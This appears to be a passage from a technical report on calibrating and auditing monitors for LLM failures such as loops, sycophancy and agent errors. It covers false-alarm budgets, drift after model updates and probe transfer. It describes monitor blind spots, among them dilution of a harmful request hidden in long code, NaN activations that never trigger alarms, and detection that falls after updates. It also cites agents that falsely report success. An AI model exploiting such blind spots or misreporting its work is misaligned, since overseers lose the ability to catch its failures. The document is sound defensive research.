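The minimum number of cases rises quickly as the budget shrinks, from 299 for a budget of 1 per cent to about 3,300 for the 0.09 per cent in the opening example. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one task count as one case. They must also come from the same mix of requests that the monitor will receive in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds set on curated harmless prompts exceeded their 5 per cent target on real users' prompts for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

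These 59 cases contain no failures, so they can't show how many failures the alarm would catch. A threshold can meet the false-alarm budget and still lie above the score of every failure. The AgentDojo monitor that caught none of 38 failures had a threshold properly certified on 100 sound cases. Estimating the detection rate requires a separate set of labelled failures, which is hard to collect when failures are rare.

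### An audit of alarms for loops

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind for loops. The researchers collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Apertus, Llama-3.1 and Mistral. They didn't provoke the loops or balance the test set, so between 3.2 and 8.6 per cent of the main test responses looped. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every test response that had reached the length limit. The researchers set thresholds on separate data so that at most 5 per cent of sound responses would raise an alarm at any token.

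This false-alarm budget held on the main test, where probes on the models' activations flagged between 4.5 and 5.6 per cent of sound responses and caught 99 to 100 per cent of loops. For Apertus, whose responses looped least often, the simplest probe's figures imply that about 37 per cent of alarms were correct. With a budget of 1 per cent, the same probe still caught 98 per cent of loops, and the share of correct alarms rose to about 70 per cent.

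Early warning was much harder. At the 5 per cent budget, the simplest probes raised their first alarm before the loop began in 66 per cent of the loops they flagged for Apertus, 59 per cent for Llama and 26 per cent for Mistral. At 1 per cent, these figures fell to 43, 18 and 8 per cent. On prompts about programming and medicine, which the probes had not been trained on, Llama's rate at the 5 per cent budget was only 20 per cent. With a tight budget, the probes therefore still detect loops well, but usually not before they begin. The early warnings of Duan and colleagues also came with many false alarms.

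AUROC showed none of this. De Negri and colleagues included a rule that flags a response only when it reaches its last permitted token. That is too late to save any tokens, but the rule's AUROC was at least 0.998 for all three models, as high as that of the best probes.

Simple text rules detected loops well. One rule, which measures how many recent tokens repeat earlier ones, caught 96 to 100 per cent of loops at the 1 per cent budget. However, its typical first alarm came 592 to 1,176 tokens after the loop began, compared with 38 to 300 for the simplest probes. An operator who only wants to stop runaway responses could use this rule and accept the wasted tokens. The models in this study are small and have no reasoning training, so the figures may not hold for long reasoning traces.

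Agents can loop too, by repeating the same actions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes monitors trained on the text, token uncertainty and tool calls recorded in healthy runs. The main monitor caught between 48 and 100 per cent of loops across nine collections of real runs with deliberately introduced failures.

On two outside benchmarks that covered failures of many kinds, the main monitor had similar AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.779. At the 5 per cent budget, it detected 4.8 per cent of failures on the first and 31.1 per cent on the second. Flagging 5 per cent of runs at random would have done as well on the first. Dubey attributes the poor result on the first to the monitor needing several steps to accumulate evidence, when 61 per cent of those failures ended within three steps of starting.

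Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had better results in *PrefixGuard* with a monitor trained on both successful and failed runs. Across four agent benchmarks, it caught between 56.1 and 93.0 per cent of failures at a nominal false-positive rate of 10 per cent. That rate holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, so any one deployed monitor can exceed it.

### Controlling the risk over a whole sequence

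Statisticians call this approach risk control. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that check a response step by step. They count a sound response as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step. One of their methods, conformal risk control, chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

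Here $n$ is the number of sound calibration cases, $\hat{R}$ is the share of them that raise an alarm, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. With a budget of 5 per cent and no alarms among the calibration cases, 19 cases are enough instead of 59, because the guarantee covers only the average over many calibration sets. An operator has just one set. If the threshold is the highest of 19 scores, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 5 per cent is $0.95^{19}$, or 38 per cent. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter method that limits this chance directly.

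A more elaborate alternative, the e-valuator, computes how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a sound one. It raises an alarm when this ratio reaches $1/\varepsilon$, or 20 for a 5 per cent budget. If the ratio is exact, a sound run of any length has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching 20. In practice the ratio has to be estimated, and for one of two models solving mathematics problems, the method exceeded its budget at both 5 and 10 per cent. The single threshold stayed within its budget and usually raised alarms earlier.

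These experiments also tested signals for wrong reasoning, mainly scores from a separate model trained to grade each step of a solution. With thresholds that flagged about 30 per cent of Mistral-7B's correct solutions, the grading model's scores caught over 90 per cent of the wrong ones, but Mistral's own token probabilities caught only about half. Mistral got 74 per cent of the problems wrong, so even the token-probability alarm would usually be right. If that alarm had the same rates for a model that failed on 10 per cent of problems, only about 16 per cent of its alarms would be right.

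The closest work on overthinking limits the harm done by stopping early. In *Conformal Thinking* (2026), the user sets a maximum error rate, such as the share of early-stopped answers that are wrong, and the method chooses a stopping threshold to stay within it. A second threshold can end the reasoning on problems the model is unlikely to solve within its budget. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) deploys the stopping rule that uses the fewest tokens among those that pass such a test, counting the tokens spent on trial answers. Neither procedure measures how often a stop identifies real overthinking. An operator can still use them to limit how many wrong answers early stopping causes, which may be what matters when the goal is to save tokens.

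Nobody appears to have published an equivalent audit for sycophancy. Published results for sycophancy probes give AUROCs or accuracies on prepared conversations, which don't show how many sound replies a fixed threshold would flag in live use. Rarity may not be the main obstacle, since Anthropic's grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of requests for personal guidance. At that rate, if a detector caught 90 per cent of sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, 64 per cent of its alarms would be correct. It is not known whether any detector performs that well on ordinary conversations, where the model often agrees with a user who is right.

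### Uses for a poor alarm

Precision of 1.8 per cent would be far too low for blocking responses automatically, but the signal could still help a reviewer. In the opening example, someone reading flagged responses would find one failure in about every 57, compared with one in every 1,000 responses read at random.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested an alarm for agents that report success when they have failed. A small classifier, working mainly from word frequencies, ranked the runs by how suspicious they looked. Reviewing the top 10 per cent found 72 per cent of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The best model grader found only 13 per cent with the same amount of reviewing. Reviewers also need to read some unflagged runs to learn what the classifier misses.

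False alarms also matter less when responding to them takes little compute. Dubey's software restarted flagged runs from their last fact-gathering step. This recovered 45 per cent of failures, against 16 per cent for a control that only resampled, and added about one model call per run.

A direct check can also catch some failures without a statistical threshold. Dubey compared the totals that agents reported with totals recomputed from their tool results. This caught 60 per cent of failures with no false alarms in 63 sound runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54 per cent and flagged 17 per cent of sound runs. Zero in 63 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.6 per cent, but a later set of 64 sound runs produced no false alarms either. Such checks work only where software can recompute the right answer.

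A poor detector can also help to estimate how common a failure is. If $p$ is now the share of all responses that it flags, the estimated share of true failures is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{p - f}{d - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model graders. In the opening example, the detector flags 5.085 per cent of responses, so the estimate is (0.05085 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or 0.1 per cent, which matches the true failure rate.

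But the operator has to know the false-positive rate very precisely. Assuming 4.9 per cent instead of 5 would more than double the estimate, to 0.22 per cent, and assuming 5.1 per cent would make it negative. These errors hardly matter when 18 per cent of responses fail. Correcting the count, like the alarm itself, therefore works well for common failures but badly for rare ones.

The correction also fails if the detector never fires. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe their company's agent for ordering food and drink. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 generated conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With no detections and no false alarms, $p$, $d$ and $f$ are all 0, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0.

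In this case a signal existed, but nothing connected it to the alarm. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model grader wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and most of these notes described problems with the cart or with confirming the order. The grader had no score for such problems, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use those scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

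## Do the signals still work when the model, its inputs or its serving system change?

Changing the model, its inputs or the serving software can shift a signal's scores, so a threshold set before the change may no longer suit them. Some changes can remove the signal altogether. Most of the evidence comes from monitors for harmful requests or from simple classification tasks, so it shows how signals can break but not how often detectors of loops or sycophancy would fail.

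### Which signals an operator can get

Any operator can analyse an answer's text, but only whoever runs the model can read its activations. Access to token probabilities depends on the provider. Thoria and colleagues could get only the top 20 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from Claude.

Some signals need the probabilities of more than the top 20 tokens. Suppose the top 20 have 90 per cent of the probability and the other 10 per cent is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. Those 1,000 tokens add 0.1 × ln 10,000, or 0.92 nats, to the entropy, and a monitor with only the top 20 misses all of it. Truncation doesn't change the margin between the top two tokens. Near-ties also remain in the list, but the near-tie share is the number of tied tokens divided by the list's length, so two tied tokens give 0.1 with 20 tokens and 0.01 with 200. Truncation shouldn't affect average negative log-likelihood,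 which Thoria and colleagues count among the damaged signals, because their formula for it uses only the top token's probability.

Newer models often return less information than older ones. Google introduced token probabilities on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that requests for token probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro worked one day and failed the next, with an error saying the model didn't support them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. Another post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer programming interface has no setting for them.

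OpenAI's models also differ in which token probabilities they return. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers got the probability of the chosen token from four models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. When they asked for two or more alternatives, three of the four returned a server error, though one developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes an empty list of probabilities whenever the answer had to follow a fixed format.

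OpenAI's interface has also rejected requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning off, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can. If the restriction still applies, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never return token probabilities.

These are mostly individual developers' reports, and some of the faults may be temporary. But a monitor that needs entropy or a margin can stop working as soon as the operator switches models. The operator could instead have a small open model read the same text and compute the signal, as Wang, McInerney and colleagues did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace.

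### A threshold that no longer fits

Even if a signal is still available after a model update, its scores may have shifted. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign ones. They then kept the probe and threshold the same while replacing the model, across 16 updates of openly available models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on two sets of prompts and the other 14 on one, which gives 18 main cases.

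The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, when the original Mistral-7B was replaced with its instruction-trained version. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, from 0.917 to 0.911, and changed by no more than that in any other main case.

An update that raises every score by the same amount can increase false positives without changing AUROC. Suppose the benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of benign prompts. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new benign mean, and about 15 per cent of benign prompts exceed it. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how harmful prompts rank against benign ones, and adding 1.3 to every score doesn't change that ranking.

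Real updates can also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim therefore tested a formula that converts each old benign score $x$ into a predicted new one:

$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x - \mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the values after it. The formula came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-positive rate in 90 per cent of 63 tests at different layers, compared with 73 per cent when only the shift in the mean was used. It needs scores from after the update, so it can explain the change but can't forecast it.

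In the ten cases where the false-positive rate at least doubled, the probe also detected more harmful prompts. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, however, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value and the detection rate fell from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. The AUROC barely changed, going from 0.978 to 0.973. This change is probably more dangerous, because an operator who notices fewer false alarms may mistake it for an improvement.

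The effect was much smaller in the study's second phase. In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine, fell by more than half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other six. Most first-phase updates turned a base model into an instruction-trained one, and the probes read prompts without the usual chat formatting. Second-phase updates mostly replaced one instruction-trained model with another, and the prompts used each model's own chat formatting. Shire and Kim can't tell which of these differences explains the smaller effect.

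The second phase is a better guide for most operators, who rarely deploy a base model. Shire and Kim also chose its updates by a rule they set before seeing any scores. Even there, whether the false-positive rate rose or fell depended on how the probe read the prompt. For the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate more than doubled when the probe averaged over the user's message. It fell by at least half when the probe read only the last position, though that version may also have used a different layer.

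The data used to update a model seems to matter more than the length of training. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the original Mistral-7B separately on general instructions and on safety data. After only 25 training steps on one of the safety datasets, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for the general instructions. Further training didn't make either rate worse. Each result comes from a single training run.

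### Re-measuring on stored prompts

To check a threshold after an update, an operator can run the benign prompts used to set it through the new model and measure what share now reach the threshold. If the share is far from 1 per cent, the operator picks a new threshold from the new scores. This requires no new labelling because the prompts are already known to be benign.

Resetting the threshold with 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cases. The number of stored prompts above the threshold also works as a warning. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this count flagged 94 per cent of those whose false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and 11 per cent of the others. A rule based on a large drop in AUROC or a low final AUROC caught 2 per cent. Some of the count's errors are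 unavoidable, because a 1 per cent target on 1,000 prompts puts only about ten above the threshold, and a count of ten varies by about three by chance.

Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. For the worst Mistral update, the probe detected 39.6 per cent of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1 per cent after the reset. As with the first threshold, the stored prompts must match the requests the monitor receives.

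The method is harder to apply to the failures in this report, where the sound cases are responses rather than prompts. A benign prompt stays benign when the model changes, but the new model may answer it differently. Some of its answers to the stored prompts may be sycophantic or contain loops, so somebody has to check them before they can serve as sound cases. Feeding the new model the old model's responses avoids the checking, but it tests the probe on text that the new model might never write.

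### Longer inputs and conversations

The inputs can change while the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on new examples of both and on prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. They made the long prompts by inserting short requests into large amounts of code.

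The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. It missed 13.7 per cent of short attacks and 99.1 per cent of long ones, because averaging dilutes the signal in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 4 each, so that it averages 4 by itself. If it is placed among 900,000 tokens of code that score −1 each, the whole prompt averages −0.999, almost the same as the code alone.

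Taking the highest score avoids the dilution, but false alarms then add up over a long text. A compromise takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest window:

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $a_j$ is a learned weight that depends on the token's activations. The table compares several of the methods:

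| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| The same, with long training examples | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
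| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The ten-token windows nearly solve the problem of long prompts without long training examples. Training on long examples worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The windowed probe did worse on conversations that began with harmless questions and became malicious over several turns. It missed 26 per cent of these attacks, although its training data included such conversations. The figures for harmless conversations are rough, since the percentages are consistent with a set of only 61 conversations.

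Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds using only short prompts, which may partly explain the probes' poor performance on long ones. A separate threshold for long inputs might help. The researchers had a practical reason to avoid long examples, but an operator can at least test the probes on them. Dilution should affect any probe that averages over a whole text, such as one that looks for a sycophantic sentence in a long reply.

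### Carrying a probe to another model

Replacing a model with one from another family raises a more basic problem, because the new model's activations represent different things. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance, even though both models have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer.

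Their solution describes each example by its similarity to a fixed set of 300 or 600 other examples, called anchors. Software joins the activations from all layers into one long list and measures the angle between the list for the new example, $u$, and the list for each anchor, $v$:

$$\arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

Rotating every list in the same way changes the numbers but not the angles between the lists. So if two models arrange examples similarly, a new example should have similar angles to the anchors in both. Researchers train the probe on the angles from one model and apply it unchanged to the angles from another. They only need to run the anchors through the new model first, without labeling anything new.

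In one test close to the failures discussed here, the probe predicted whether a model's final answer to a mathematics problem would be right, once the model had written 128 tokens of its solution. The probe's average AUROC was 0.818 when it was trained and tested on the same model and 0.780 when it was transferred from another model, so it kept 88 per cent of its advantage over chance. The transferred probe did as well as an ordinary probe trained directly on the new model (0.779). Across all the kinds of task, the share kept was between 85 and 99 per cent. For these figures, Bakker and Louizos picked the source probe that worked best on other models for which they had labels.

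Transfer can still fail completely. On mathematics, the transferred probe's AUROC on GPT-OSS-20B was 0.524, which is near chance. A probe trained on that model reached about 0.79, so the model did contain a usable signal. Transfer to Llama-3.2-3B was also near chance on a test of common misconceptions, which that model often answers wrongly. Operators can't recognise such a failure from unlabelled scores, so they need to check a transferred probe on some labelled examples from the new model before relying on it.

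Bakker and Louizos found larger losses when they measured detection at a 10 per cent false-positive rate instead of by AUROC. A good AUROC on the new model also doesn't mean that the old threshold still fits, as the Mistral updates show.

Anchors can also help with smaller changes. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on examples of refusals, probes based on anchors from all layers held up better than ordinary probes, which lost between 0.051 and 0.097 AUROC, averaged over layers. Shire and Kim saw much smaller losses after their own fine-tuning and could not explain the difference. AUROC can therefore fall after an update, so an operator should check it along with the false-positive rate.

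### Batch size and rounding

The same model can produce slightly different activations depending on how many requests the server processes together and how precisely it stores numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe under one configuration and tested it under others. The configurations used batches of 4, 8 or 16 requests and stored numbers in 32 bits or in one of two 16-bit formats.

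On a fixed prompt, only 0.076 per cent of verdicts, or about one in 1,300, changed between two configurations. Most of these changes came from bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds about eight times as coarsely as float16.

Once the models began generating text with bfloat16, a different batch size changed the first generated token in 2.1 per cent of cases, and by the twentieth token the two runs were on different tokens in 25 per cent. A probe that read the twentieth token changed its verdict in 2.8 per cent of cases overall. The rate was 0.15 per cent where the two runs had matching tokens and 12.9 per cent where the text had diverged. The diverged cases, about a fifth of the total, account for nearly all the changed verdicts. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size changed, the text never diverged and none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

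Average accuracy at the twentieth token changed by only 0.31 percentage points, because nearly as many verdicts changed in one direction (6,671) as in the other (6,813). AUROC changed by at most 0.0005. Rounding affects cases close to the threshold but doesn't push scores in a consistent direction, so it isn't a reason to reset the threshold. An update can shift most of the benign scores in the same direction and so multiply the false alarms.

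Whether a changed verdict is an error depends on what the probe detects. A film review's sentiment doesn't depend on what the model writes next, so in Khatri's test at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. With sycophancy, conflicting verdicts could both be right, because the model may defer to the user in one run and not in the other.

An operator who needs repeatable verdicts can use serving software that fixes the order of additions, though this slowed generation in the test by Thinking Machines. The operator can also run the finished text through the model again under fixed settings and apply the probe to that run. This makes the verdict on a given text repeatable, but two generation runs can still produce different texts.

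Khatri's batches were small for a commercial service, and the two tasks were easy. Monitors with very low false-positive rates may be more sensitive. One configuration failed outright because the activations of Gemma-3-4B grew too large for float16, and most of the stored values became undefined. In standard computer arithmetic, an undefined value never counts as greater than a threshold, so a monitor that doesn't check for such values would not raise an alarm.

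### Injecting faults to time the alarm

Finding out how many failures a monitor misses after a change requires introducing faults on purpose, because re-measuring on benign cases shows only how often it raises false alarms. After the Mistral update that halved detection, benign cases would have shown only that false alarms had become rarer. Injected faults also let engineers measure how long the alarm takes, since they know exactly when the fault began. In a real incident they often have to guess, as in the service faults at Anthropic and OpenAI.

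Gaikwad defines the measurements for such a test. An operator first sends ordinary traffic through a test system with no fault and counts the alarms, which are all false. The operator then introduces one fault, such as a rise in the share of answers that the supplied documents don't support, and records whether and when the alarm goes off. The detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm, and the coverage is the share of such trials in which the alarm goes off.

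Detection delay is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the share of faults caught. Lowering the threshold makes an alarm faster but also adds false alarms. A monitor that catches only one fault in ten may still have a short average delay if it catches that one quickly. Delay also depends on traffic, because a monitor that tracks a rate has to collect enough requests. Collecting 1,000 requests takes 100 seconds at ten per second and nearly 17 minutes at one per second.

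The size and timing of the fault also need to vary. Gaikwad defines faults that begin at full strength, grow steadily, or come and go. Coverage will usually be lower for a fault that affects 1 per cent of answers than for one that affects 20 per cent, so an operator should report coverage for each size. The result also depends on where the monitor is connected. If a filter removes bad answers before they reach the monitor, the test partly measures the filter's performance.

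The document is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. This first version dates from August 2026, and no working group has adopted it. It expires on 12 February 2027 unless somebody updates or replaces it. The document only defines terms. A companion document is meant to describe the test procedure, but it did not exist when Gaikwad submitted the proposal.

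Gaikwad's list of faults covers refusals, unsupported answers, policy violations and faults confined to one model version, and treats inconsistent answers separately. It omits loops, overthinking and sycophancy, but these could be added. An operator could inject loops by mixing recorded looping responses into test traffic. Sycophancy would be harder to inject realistically, because the monitor has to be tested on replies that resemble the current model's own. Gaikwad restricts all such tests to systems isolated from real users, so the measured delay applies to live traffic only to the extent that the test traffic resembles it.
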